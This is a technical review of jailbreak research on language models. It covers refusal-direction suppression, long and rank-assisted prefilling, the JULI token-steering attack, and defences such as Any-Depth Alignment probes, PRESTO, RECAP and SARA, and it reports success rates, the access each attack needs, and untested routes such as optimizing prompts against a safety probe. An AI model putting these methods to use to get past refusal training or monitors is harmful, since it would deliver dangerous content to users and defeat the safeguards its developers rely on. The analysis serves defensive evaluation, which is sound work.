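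Huang and colleagues report in their abstract that IRIS succeeded 25% of the time against circuit breakers, compared with 2.5% for GCG with full access to the model. These figures come from very different attacks. For the 25%, they combined IRIS with AutoDAN to optimize a single universal prompt on the undefended Llama-3, then applied it to HarmBench requests on the defended model. They took the 2.5% from the original circuit-breaker paper, where GCG attacked the defended model directly. IRIS had less access to the defended model, which makes its result more impressive, but it also had AutoDAN's hand-written starting prompts, which GCG did not.

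A fairer comparison uses AutoDAN with and without the refusal penalty. On 50 new AdvBench requests, transferred AutoDAN prompts succeeded 34% of the time against Llama-3 with circuit breakers. Adding the penalty raised this to 46%, a difference of six requests, which is well within sampling error. Against a Mistral model with circuit breakers, the penalty lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 70% to 56%. IRIS with GCG's optimizer had the highest success rates on both defended models, 74% and 90%, but the paper reports no matching result for plain GCG. Much of the 25% may therefore reflect how well readable prompts transfer to circuit-breaker models, with or without a refusal penalty.

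The main limitation of IRIS against recovery training is that its penalty applies only at the last token of the prompt, before the answer starts. A suffix could suppress the refusal direction at that point and still leave the model free to refuse 50 tokens later. The suffix stays in the context, so it may still have an effect later, but the loss neither measures nor rewards this.

Cakar and colleagues vary where the penalty applies. Their activation-guided GCG has no target string and minimizes only the refusal direction, at one layer and one token position, at all positions in one layer, at one position across all layers, or at all layers and positions. They present the comparison as a test of whether a model represents refusal in one place or throughout. Their abstract reports that suppressing refusal everywhere works better than suppressing it at a single site. An earlier workshop abstract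 for the same work, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, reports the opposite and concludes that refusal is localized.

The published results are inconclusive because the ranking depends on the judge. All the suffixes in the table below come from 200 search steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful (LlamaGuard) | Harmful (HarmBench) |
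|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty at one site | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Penalty everywhere | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed by hand | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Suppressing refusal everywhere works better than suppressing it at a single site when measured by phrase matching or LlamaGuard, but worse when measured by HarmBench's judge. Both suffixes score 9% or less on LlamaGuard and HarmBench's judge, so the differences on those two measures amount to a few answers from one suffix per method.

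Suffixes trained only to suppress refusal produced answers without refusal phrases 91% of the time, but almost none of those answers were harmful. Removing the direction by hand produced harmful answers more than half the time, so the model was capable of giving them. The suffixes apparently weakened refusal enough to change the model's wording without making it comply, or led it to write something irrelevant. This resembles the adaptive attack on backtracking, where resets became rarer but most of the answers without a reset were still harmless.

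All of these attacks also depend on a single direction capturing refusal. *INSEP* (2026), which describes a defence against removing that direction, notes that researchers still dispute this and cites work that found several independent refusal directions. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) found that removing several directions at once worked better than removing one on all eight models it tested. On Mistral-7B with circuit breakers, removing several directions produced harmful answers to 25.8% of HarmBench requests, while removing one direction failed, as did GCG. However, Huang and colleagues report that on Llama-3 with circuit breakers, removing a single direction taken from the undefended model worked on 94% of 50 requests. Whether one direction is enough may depend on the model.

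An attack can avoid choosing a direction in advance by training a classifier on the activations. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) found that such a classifier can predict a refusal from the early and middle layers, before the model has written anything. Using the classifier's score to guide AutoDAN matched or improved its success rates on two small models in about half the search time, since each candidate prompt needed only part of a forward pass. But this score, too, is a signal about the opening of the response. No one has published an attack that suppresses a refusal direction throughout a long harmful answer from a recovery-trained model.

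### What an added term costs

Adding a penalty takes little compute, but it can make the search worse. A token swap that makes the target more likely may also make a refusal more likely, and GCG will reject the swap if the penalty rises by more than the target loss falls. The reset penalty is especially likely to cause this problem because it is a sum with no weight to scale it down. If RESET has a 13.5% chance at each of 20 positions, the penalty is 60, enough to outweigh the target loss for much of the search.

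The clearest measurement of such a drawback comes from research outside jailbreaking. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a passage containing a false statement, for example that the BBC developed macOS, and used GCG to optimize a 20-token suffix on the passage so that the model would answer from it. The models sometimes stated the false fact and then corrected themselves, much as models trained to recover do after a harmful prefix.

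Ho and colleagues added a penalty on the answer that the model gave without the suffix. The success rate fell from 0.996 to about 0.82, and doubling the penalty's weight made no further difference. The penalty also didn't help with follow-up questions. Because the baseline was already almost perfect, a penalty could lower the success rate much more than it could raise it. This isn't true for an attacker whose suffix usually fails, and on Llama-3, IRIS gained far more from its penalty than Ho and colleagues lost from theirs. Their result still shows that penalizing an unwanted answer can substantially weaken an attack, even when the penalty describes that answer exactly.

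They had more success by changing what the target covered. In one experiment they repeated the question later in the conversation, where Llama-3.1-8B often withdrew the false answer. On 48 items where this had happened, running 150 more search steps on the original question kept the false answer in place only 14.6% of the time, while running the same number of steps on a loss that included the repeated question kept it in place 95.8% of the time. If jailbreaks behave the same way, the growing target may contribute more than the penalty to the attack on backtracking.

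The ending of the target also affected the success rate. When the target was the false answer followed by "because", the model had to elaborate, and the attack succeeded on 75.0% of 60 items. In the failures, the model stated the false fact and then argued against it. When the target was the false answer followed by a period and the end-of-turn token, all 60 attempts succeeded, because the model had finished its answer and had no opportunity to retract it. The period alone was enough on Llama and Mistral, while Gemma also needed the end-of-turn token.

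A jailbreak could use the same trick only when a very short answer is enough to do harm. For a longer answer, the end-of-turn token would have to come after the complete harmful text, so the attacker would need to already have that text and force the model to produce every word of it.

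## Prefilling attacks adapted to recovery training

An attacker who controls the start of the answer doesn't need to search for a suffix. Recovery training nearly stops the plain prefilling attack, but it only uses prefixes up to a certain length and relies on the model choosing its own tokens afterwards. One adapted attack therefore prefills hundreds or thousands of tokens, and in another the attacker keeps choosing tokens after the prefill ends. Both attacks are adaptive, although neither optimizes a loss over the prompt.

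### Prefills of hundreds or thousands of tokens

Qi and colleagues trained on harmful prefixes of at most 100 tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful text that long, so the researchers first used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make a GPT model that answered every prompt in four benchmarks of harmful requests. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens.

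To test at depth $d$, they put the first $d$ tokens of one of these answers at the start of the attacked model's response and let the model continue. They then looked for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" in the next 50 tokens. The refusal rate is the share of requests for which they found such a phrase.

At 500 tokens, Google's ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while a version trained with safety recovery examples refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time. That version had refused about 90% of the time at 100 tokens, the longest prefix in Qi and colleagues' recipe, so its recovery weakened considerably with depth but did not disappear. The paper's text also gives a figure of about 40% for recovery training at 500 tokens, without naming a model. That may be an average that includes the recovery-trained Llama-2, in which case Llama-2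 did worse than Gemma.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues describe this as an arms race in which recovery training only moves the point of failure further into the answer. They attribute this limit to conflicting training goals, with ordinary instruction-following rewarding smooth continuations and recovery examples rewarding abrupt interruptions. A developer could train on longer prefixes, but the paper's comparison includes no model trained that way, so it doesn't show how far the point of failure could move.

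The refusal rates also do not translate directly into attack success rates. A model that doesn't refuse within 50 tokens may still refuse later, decline in words that aren't on the list, or write something useless. The short window could miss many later refusals. If the model were equally likely to start a refusal at every token, a refusal rate of 58.1% over 50 tokens would mean a chance of about 1.7% per token, and only about one answer in 200 would reach 300 tokens without a refusal. The real chance probably falls as the harmful text grows, so more answers than that would reach 300 tokens. Even so, a longer window could only have raised the measured refusal rates.

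A more basic objection is that an attacker with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already has much of what they want. This objection is weaker if the prefill doesn't need to contain anything useful. In examples from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that 100 to 200 tokens of generic or placeholder text were enough to get harmful answers, some longer than 4,000 tokens. These are selected examples, but on AdvBench the model refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill and only 0% to 15% of the time after longer ones. The researchers call Claude Sonnet 4 deeply aligned but don't show that its training included recovery examples, so this result is weak evidence about recovery training. Anthropic retired the model from its API in June 2026.

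### Checking the answer from the start of a new turn

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' own remedy does not change the model's weights. A chat model reads a conversation in a fixed format, with a few marker tokens, called the assistant header, before each of its turns. Ordinary refusal training teaches the model to refuse immediately after this header, so the researchers reasoned that inserting it again partway through an answer might bring the refusal back.

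Any-Depth Alignment does this in two ways. The "rethinking" version pauses the answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it throws the copy away and the original answer continues.

The other version adds the header but generates nothing. It reads the model's internal state at one of the header tokens with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the state's components. If the probe classifies the answer as harmful, the software stops it. The researchers trained a probe for each model on about 600,000 such states, taken every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless answers. The probes were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out answers, clearly more accurate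 than probes that read the last token the model had written. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between harmful and harmless answers at the header became clearer as the answers got longer.

The table shows refusal rates on Gemma-2-9B after a 500-token harmful prefill. Self-Defense is an older method that prompts the model to judge whether its previous response was harmful, and Granite Guardian is a separate safety classifier from IBM.

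| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Safety recovery examples | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Self-Defense | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Granite Guardian | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

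Both versions did far better than recovery training. But the probe was only slightly better than existing ways of checking the text, and the rethinking version did worse than simply asking the model about its answer. The probe's main advantage is speed. It reuses computation the model has already done, so a check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, while a separate classifier takes close to half a second for a 10,000-token answer. The probe also stayed near 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens on all the open-weight models tested. The rethinking version did worse on models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model.

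The near-perfect scores may overstate how well the probe generalizes. According to the paper's appendix, the probe's harmful training examples came from a jailbroken GPT model, apparently the same one that wrote the test prefills, while the harmless examples came from public datasets. The probe could therefore have learned to detect that model's writing style as well as harm. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also caught most harmful answers that the attacked models wrote themselves under suffix attacks and other prompt-based attacks.

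The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to interpret. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues could not access its internal states or insert header tokens directly, so they added a second assistant message after the harmful prefill, containing only the word "assistant". The refusal rate rose to at least 90% at every depth. They assumed that the extra message added a new header. However, Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the current reference page for its API, states that the API combines consecutive assistant messages into a single turn. If it already did so at the time, Claude received the harmful text followed by a stray word, with no new header, and the refusals, though real, would not show that a header caused them.

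Fine-tuning did much less damage to the probe than to recovery training. After 50 steps of instruction tuning on harmless data, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from about 90% to 10%. With the probe, the rate was still above 99% after 1,000 steps. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the rate with the probe was about 90% on Gemma and close to 100% on Llama-2.

The paper tests Any-Depth Alignment against deep prefills, adversarial prompts and fine-tuning, but none of these attacks targets the header or the probe. An attacker could target the probe by adapting methods such as IRIS, which optimizes a prompt to suppress a refusal direction inside the model, to penalize the probe's score instead. The probe reads a state that depends on the whole conversation, including any text the attacker adds to the prompt. The near-100% refusal rates therefore apply to attacks that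 don't target the probe, and its resistance to a targeted attack is still unknown.

### Why a harmful token can become unlikely and keep a high rank

After a deep prefill, the model still chooses every later token. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (Vega and Singh, 2026) describes an attack called Rank-Assisted Prefilling, in which the attacker chooses those tokens too. At each step, the attacker looks at the model's 20 most likely next tokens, ignores those that would start a refusal and selects one that continues the harmful answer. Each selected token is in effect one more prefilled token, so the attack extends plain prefilling. Vega and Singh report that it extracts harmful content from models trained with safety recovery examples.

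The attack works because recovery training can make a harmful token very unlikely without greatly lowering its rank among the possible next tokens. Suppose a model is answering the placeholder request "Tell me how to do X" and has just written "Step 1:". The numbers below are invented.

| Next token | Probability before recovery training | Probability after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (starts a refusal) | 0.001 | 0.970 | 1 |
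| "Sorry" (starts a refusal) | 0.001 | 0.020 | 2 |
| "Gather" | 0.600 | 0.006 | 3 |
| "Collect" | 0.200 | 0.002 | 4 |
| All other tokens together | 0.198 | 0.002 | 5 and below |

"Gather" is now a hundred times less likely, and a model sampling its own tokens would start a refusal 99% of the time. But "Gather" has only dropped from first to third in the ranking, so someone who skips the refusals still finds it first.

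The usual training loss makes this outcome easy to reach. A model gives each token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If training only raises the scores of refusal tokens, the softmax denominator grows and the probabilities of all other tokens shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Training on a refusal token $r$ also lowers the other scores, but the gradient of the loss $-\log p(r)$ with respect to the score of another token $v$ is just $p(v)$. For "Gather", this gradient falls from 0.6 at the start of training to 0.006 by the end. Once refusal is very likely, reordering the remaining tokens can barely reduce the loss.

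Real training changes weights that affect many scores at once, so it may reorder some scores. But the loss doesn't specifically require harmful tokens to leave the top 20, which is a small part of a vocabulary that usually has at least tens of thousands of tokens.

The two ways of choosing tokens can give very different results over a long answer. The probability that a model samples a particular harmful continuation is the product

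$$\prod_i p(h_i \mid x, h_{<i})$$

If every token in a 100-token continuation had a probability of 0.006, this product would be about $10^{-222}$, and the model would never produce that text by sampling. Rank-Assisted Prefilling needs only that

$$\operatorname{rank}(h_i \mid x, h_{<i}) \le 20 \quad \text{for every } i$$

and a continuation in which every token ranks third easily meets this condition. Deep safety alignment as recovery training pursues it concerns the product, so a model can do very well by that standard and still be open to the attack.

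The attack may also get easier as it proceeds, because each selected token lengthens the harmful text in the context and recovery weakens with depth. An attacker might therefore need to override the model often at first and only occasionally later. Choosing tokens by rank could then build a deep prefill without a prepared harmful answer, which would connect the two adaptations. Measuring how often the attacker has to override the model at each depth would test this.

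### PRESTO

Vega and Singh argue that recovery training should match the order of tokens in its target distribution as well as their probabilities. The training data always follow a harmful prefix with a refusal, so a model that had fully learned this pattern would rank tokens for different ways of refusing near the top and tokens that continue the harm much lower.

Their method, PRESTO (PRefill attEntion STOpping), adds a training term that regularizes the model's attention to the harmful prefilled tokens, rather than adjusting the ranks directly. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Words that naturally follow "Step 1:" rank highly because the model attends to "Step 1:" and the text before it. If the prefill contributes little, the prediction should look more like the one the model makes at the start of an answer, where refusals dominate.

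Under Rank-Assisted Prefilling, PRESTO improved the mean StrongREJECT score on three popular open-weight models, by a factor of 4.7 in the best case. StrongREJECT grades how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, with 0 for a refusal, so lower is better. The factor alone does not show how safe the models became. A fall from 0.47 to 0.10 and a fall from 0.047 to 0.010 are both 4.7-fold improvements, but only a final score of 0.010 would mean that the attack had nearly stopped working.

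This was a harder test than most recovery-trained models have faced, because Rank-Assisted Prefilling was designed to defeat recovery training. But it was not designed to defeat PRESTO, and the paper's abstract mentions no attack that was. One such attack might supply the same information outside the prefill, since PRESTO reduces attention only to prefilled tokens.

### JULI: learning which tokens to raise

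Rank-Assisted Prefilling requires some way of recognizing the harmful candidates among the 20. In a related attack, a small neural network learns to make a similar selection. Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025), in *JULI*, take the model's log-probabilities for the next token and pass them to a network called BiasNet, which computes an adjustment for each token:

$$\log \tilde p(v) = \log p(v) + F_\theta(\log p)_v$$

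The attack samples the next token from the adjusted distribution, appends it to the answer and repeats. $F_\theta$ is BiasNet, which is trained on 100 harmful questions with answers to raise the adjusted probability of each answer token. The attacked model's weights stay fixed, and BiasNet has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the model.

The idea depends on an observation much like Vega and Singh's. Wang and colleagues found that more than 85% of the tokens in prepared harmful answers were among the attacked models' five most likely tokens at that position. The models mostly favoured a refusal at the start of an answer but still ranked the words of a harmful one highly.

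The table compares JULI with a plain affirmative prefill on AdvBench requests, using the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained version. The harmful score runs from 1 (a clean refusal) to 5. Wang and colleagues designed the info score, which runs from 0 to 5, to measure how informative an answer is, and it agreed with their own ratings better than the harmful score did.

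| Model | Attack | Harmful score | Info score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Affirmative prefill | 2.51 | 1.74 |
| Ordinary | JULI | 4.22 | 3.50 |
| Recovery-trained | Affirmative prefill | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| Recovery-trained | JULI | 4.72 | 3.98 |

Recovery training stopped the prefill completely but gave no protection against JULI. JULI's scores were somewhat higher on the recovery-trained model. The increase probably means little, because the scores were slightly lower on a second benchmark (3.84 against 3.92 for harm), and in a separate test on Llama-3-8B, changing only the random seed moved the harmful score between 3.35 and 3.73.

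An attacker who adjusts every token may be partly writing the answer. With 20 options at each step, someone who already knew the answer could steer almost any model a long way towards it. Wang and colleagues tested for this on the ordinary Llama-2 by sampling from BiasNet's output without adding the model's own log-probabilities. The info score fell from 3.50 to 0.88 and the sample outputs were mostly gibberish, so most of the useful content came from the attacked model, with BiasNet selecting it. They did not report this control for the recovery-trained model.

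Circuit breakers held up better than recovery training. They reduced JULI's info score from 3.44 to 2.35 on Llama-3-8B, while recovery training did not reduce it on Llama-2. The comparison is rough because the base models differ, but it is consistent with circuit breakers damaging the internal states that produce harmful tokens and recovery training mainly adding a refusal on top of them. An info score of 2.35 is still far from safe.

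### What access each attack needs

None of these attacks needs gradients through the attacked model. They differ in how much of its output the attacker must see and control.

| Attack | Access to the model | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| Deep prefill | Ability to write the start of the answer | A long harmful or placeholder text |
| Rank-Assisted Prefilling | The 20 most likely tokens at each step, and control over which one comes next | A way to recognize harmful candidates |
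| JULI, full version | All log-probabilities, the weights of the output layer and control over sampling | 100 harmful questions with answers |
| JULI, API version | The five highest log-probabilities, and the ability to continue a partial answer | The same 100 examples |

The results on recovery-trained Llama-2 come from the full version of JULI. The API version sends the question and the answer so far, receives one new token with its alternatives, chooses a token and sends the longer answer back. It is weaker, with a harmful score of 3.12 on the ordinary Llama-3-8B against 4.57 for the full version, but it still scored 4.19 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose weights are private.

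All four attacks therefore make the model continue an answer that someone else has partly written or selected. A provider can block them by not accepting partial answers. The attacks that depend on ranks or log-probabilities also fail if the provider doesn't return those.

### Providers that no longer accept prefills

Even when Anthropic offered prefilling, developers could not combine it with extended thinking. Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling model by model, starting with Claude Opus 4.6. The release note gives no reason, so safety may not have been the motive. The migration guide for Claude Sonnet 5 lists the same restriction for that model and Sonnet 4.6, and *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists it for those two models and Fable 5. The guide for Fable 5.2, the newest Fable model, lists no change to this part of the API.

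The API still supports prefilling on models that allow it. Anthropic's reference page still explains how to use it, and its model list includes three models from before version 4.6: Claude Haiku 4.5 (no end date), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (end date November 30, 2026), and Claude Opus 4.5 (end date January 22, 2027). Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 presumably still accept prefills.

Newer models that normally reject prefills can accept one in a narrow case. If a model stops partway through an answer because of a policy refusal, a developer can sometimes send the partial text to another model to continue. The developer must send a token from the refusal, the same request and the text the first model produced, all within five minutes, so an attacker can't use this to insert an answer of their own.

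Callers can still supply earlier assistant messages, and the API does not guarantee that Claude wrote them. Unlike with prefilling, the model then begins a new turn with a new header, where refusal training has the most effect.

Providers differ on whether they accept prefills. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a documentation page for the multi-provider library LiteLLM, lists DeepSeek's hosted chat model as accepting them, although the page's sample response dates from 2024.

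These restrictions can't protect open-weight models, whose users control every token in the context. Those users can also leave out Any-Depth Alignment, which Zhang, Estornell and colleagues recommend mainly for servers under the operator's control. Recovery training and PRESTO change the weights, so they remain in place after a download until the user changes the weights again.

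## Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, then a marker token, then its final answer. The model may start reasoning towards a harmful answer and turn back before the reasoning ends, or it may reason harmfully to the end and refuse only in the final answer. Studies differ in which of these kinds of recovery they measure.

### Why a target in the answer is expensive

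GCG has to compute the probability of its target string under every suffix it tries. In an ordinary model, the target comes right after the prompt. In a reasoning model, a target $t$ in the final answer comes after reasoning $c$ that the model writes itself, so its probability is a sum over everything the model might write there:

$$p(t \mid x, s) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x, s)\; p(t \mid x, s, c)$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly. The attacker could choose one piece of reasoning in advance and force the model to write it, but including that reasoning would make the target string very long and its wording loss high.

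The attacker could instead let the model write new reasoning for each suffix. GCG tries 512 suffixes at each of 500 steps, so with 1,000 tokens of reasoning per suffix, the model would generate 256 million tokens for a single request. Losses on sampled answers, like the one in REINFORCE, don't need a fixed text, but the model would still have to generate all the reasoning.

### GCG aimed at the start of the reasoning

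Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, considered it infeasible to optimize for a target in the answer, because the reasoning before it sometimes exceeded 1,000 tokens. They instead put an affirmative target at the start of the reasoning, so that the model would write a harmful answer in place of its reasoning.

The attacked model had 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues had trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers to harmful requests and useful answers to harmless ones. This was not recovery training, because it included no harmful prefixes.

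Under attack, the model still closed its reasoning with the usual marker in 68.65% of responses, and 7.2% of those had a harmful final answer. Of the responses without the marker, 16.2% were harmful. The overall ASR calculated from these figures is about 10%, compared with about 18%, calculated the same way, for a model that had only learned to imitate written reasoning.

These rates probably understate the danger, partly because of the scoring. In some responses, the model wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, then gave a safe answer after the marker that ends the reasoning section. The judge scored only the text after the marker, so it counted these attacks as failures. That is reasonable if a provider hides the reasoning from users, but an attacker who can run GCG has the weights and can read everything the model writes.

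The target was also weak. In other responses, the model wrote the affirmative opening and immediately switched to a refusal, the same reversal that Thompson and Sklar saw in ordinary models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more compute or a better target could produce a stronger attack. They suggest a target that reads like the start of a reasoning trace leading to a harmful answer. An attacker could select such openings much as AdvPrefix does for ordinary answers, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

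### Prefilled reasoning without recovery training

A prefilling attack can also supply the start of the reasoning. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 32 open-weight models. They used another model to turn each request into a short opening such as "Okay, I need to come up with strategies to do X". In a stronger version, they added more encouragement around this opening.

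On average, the stronger prefill raised the ASR by 34.6 percentage points when the models reasoned and by 41.4 points when they answered directly. Putting the same text at the end of the user's prompt raised it by only 2.8 and 5.0 points, respectively. A response counted as unsafe if either its reasoning or its answer was unsafe, so these figures don't show where any recovery took place.

For nine reasoning models, Li and colleagues also report the two parts separately. The table gives averages for the stronger text.

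| Position of the attacker's text | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answer | Either unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 6.7% | 8.5% | 11.8% |
| Start of the reasoning | 26.0% | 16.6% | 32.5% |

With prefilled reasoning, both the reasoning and the answer must have been unsafe in about 10.1% of responses (26.0 + 16.6 − 32.5). So roughly three in five responses with unsafe reasoning still ended in a safe answer, although Li and colleagues had given these models no recovery training. The true share may be lower, because their judge sometimes flagged reasoning as unsafe just for discussing a harmful request before refusing it. Another 6.5% of responses had safe reasoning but an unsafe answer.

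The models behind these averages differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had an ASR of 0% on AdvBench when it reasoned and 35.2% when it answered directly. For ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, prefilling raised the ASR from 0.6% to 96.5% in the worst case.

Among commercial models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 1.5% to 75.8% on AdvBench, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 stayed below 4%. For most of these services, the researchers sent the prefill as a partial assistant message. If a service starts a new turn after that message instead of continuing it, a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model resisted the prefill.

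### RECAP: training on flawed reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, found that models tend to follow whatever reasoning they are given. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from a weakly aligned 1.5-billion-parameter model and had four larger models continue it. The average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%. Reasoning from the safest of the five models raised the weakest model's share from 14% to 51%.

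RECAP training gives the model flawed reasoning and rewards it for reaching a good answer anyway. The training set has 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models often refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests come with up to 500 words of prefilled reasoning. For harmful requests, a weakly aligned model wrote the reasoning, and the researchers used a safety classifier to pick an unsafe version. For harmless requests, the reasoning argues for an unnecessary refusal.

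The model writes 16 continuations for each request, and a separate model scores each final answer. Continuation $i$ with score $R_i$ then gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}$$

RECAP favours better-than-average continuations, as the REINFORCE attack does, but it changes the model instead of the prompt. Like training on safety recovery examples, it does not train the model to produce the prefilled tokens. But safety recovery examples fix the wording of the refusal and the point where it starts, which RECAP leaves to the model. The score depends only on the final answer, so a model that follows the flawed reasoning to the end and then refuses can earn the full reward.

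The prefilled reasoning has to be flawed for this training to work. When Peng and colleagues prefilled safe reasoning instead, the model became less safe than with no prefills, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing the safe reasoning.

They trained two open models that DeepSeek made by teaching Llama-8B and Qwen-14B to imitate its R1 reasoning model. The table shows the share of unsafe final answers on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. "Ordinary RL" means the same reinforcement learning without prefills.

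| Test | Model | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Llama-8B | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Prefilled reasoning | Llama-8B | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Prefilled reasoning | Qwen-14B | 19.5% | 1.9% |
| All reasoning replaced | Llama-8B | 29.7% | 1.9% |
| All reasoning replaced | Qwen-14B | 26.5% | 3.5% |

The test prefills came from a different model than the training prefills, though one from the same family, so RECAP did not just teach models to recognize one model's style. RECAP also reduced unnecessary refusals, whereas DeRTa had increased them. On XSTest, Llama-8B gave helpful answers to 91.9% of the harmless questions with RECAP, compared with 78.0% after ordinary RL.

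Backtracking did worse than either method in this comparison. Peng and colleagues trained the same Llama-8B to use a RESET token, and it gave unsafe answers to 32.5% of requests with prefilled reasoning, down from 55.0% for the original model. They don't report how often the model reset, so it is unclear whether it failed to reset or reset and then answered harmfully.

### Replacing or restarting the reasoning

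In one of two tests that Peng and colleagues describe as adaptive, the attacker writes the entire reasoning section and closes it with the end-of-reasoning marker, so the model can recover only in its final answer. RECAP models still answered safely at least 96% of the time, even though their training prefills had always left them room to reason further.

In the other test, the model first continues from the flawed reasoning and answers. The attacker then adds a sentence telling it to disregard the discussion, reinserts the flawed reasoning and has it answer again. After three rounds, 2.6% of the RECAP model's answers were unsafe, compared with 30.4% for the model trained with ordinary RL. The second-round figures, 1.9% and 29.7%, are identical to the Llama-8B results for complete replacement. This could be a coincidence, since both tests use the same requests, or a copying error.

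In both tests, the attacker takes text from a weak model and changes only how much of it to use or how often, without searching for reasoning that works against RECAP in particular. A stronger test would generate many pieces of flawed reasoning, keep those that most often lead the RECAP model to a harmful answer, and refine them.

Peng and colleagues also ran GCG against Llama-8B and, like Kim and colleagues, used an affirmative target in the reasoning. The loss again covered only an opening. The ASR on AdvBench was 69.8% for the original model, 29.0% after ordinary RL and 11.9% after RECAP. CodeAttack, which involves no optimization against the model, succeeded more often than GCG against the RECAP model, with an ASR between 15.2% and 21.2% depending on the format.

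The timing of recovery suggests why the opening is a poor target. Peng and colleagues located the first point where a RECAP model reconsidered its reasoning after a harmful prefill. In 68.9% of cases, this point came after the first quarter of the reasoning the model wrote itself, and in 12.0% it came in the last quarter. An attack that suppresses recovery only in the first few tokens would miss most of these points.

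The same data suggest that targeting the answer may take less computation than the 1,000-token estimate implies. The RECAP version of Qwen-14B wrote only about 200 tokens of reasoning per request in the prefilling test, compared with more than 6,000 on competition mathematics. At 200 tokens, GCG would need to generate about 51 million tokens per request, which is still a lot but only a fifth of the total at 1,000 tokens.

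### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

All of the RECAP results above measure final answers. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) scored the reasoning separately in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. They call reasoning safety-aware if at least one sentence in it states that the request is harmful and gives this as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. They also report how often the reasoning and the answer disagree about safety. They call such disagreement "deceptive", though it doesn't require intent to deceive.

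Their training method, SARA, uses flawed prefills like RECAP's but rewards both parts of the output. For a harmful request, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{reasoning}}\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

where $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ and $R_{\text{answer}}$ are safety scores between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number that come before the first safety-aware sentence. If there is no such sentence, $k = N$ and the left-hand term is zero. The formula has no separate penalty for a mismatch, but a safe answer after reasoning that never recognizes the harm earns at most half the reward. Recognizing the harm earlier earns more.

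The table gives results on StrongREJECT with prefilled reasoning. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues trained the RECAP versions themselves.

| Model | Training | Safety-aware reasoning | Safe answer | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 53.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | RECAP | 57.8% | 99.4% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-14B | None added | 32.9% | 53.7% | 25.6% |
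| Qwen-14B | RECAP | 70.9% | 99.0% | 19.5% |
| Qwen-14B | SARA | 77.0% | 95.9% | 15.3% |

On Qwen3-8B, RECAP made almost every answer safe but hardly changed how often the model recognized the harm while reasoning, so much of its recovery happened in the final answer. On Qwen-14B, RECAP improved both answer safety and recognition of harm. SARA produced more recovery within the reasoning on both models, but also more unsafe answers (2.6% versus RECAP's 0.6% on Qwen3-8B, and 4.2% versus 1.0% on Qwen-14B). SARA would therefore be the better choice when attackers can read the reasoning, and RECAP when they see only the answer.

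SARA was trained with the same judge that scored safety-aware reasoning in the evaluation, which could bias the scores in its favour. However, two judges not used in training also rated SARA's reasoning on Qwen3-8B as safety-aware more often than RECAP's, by 15 and 18 percentage points.

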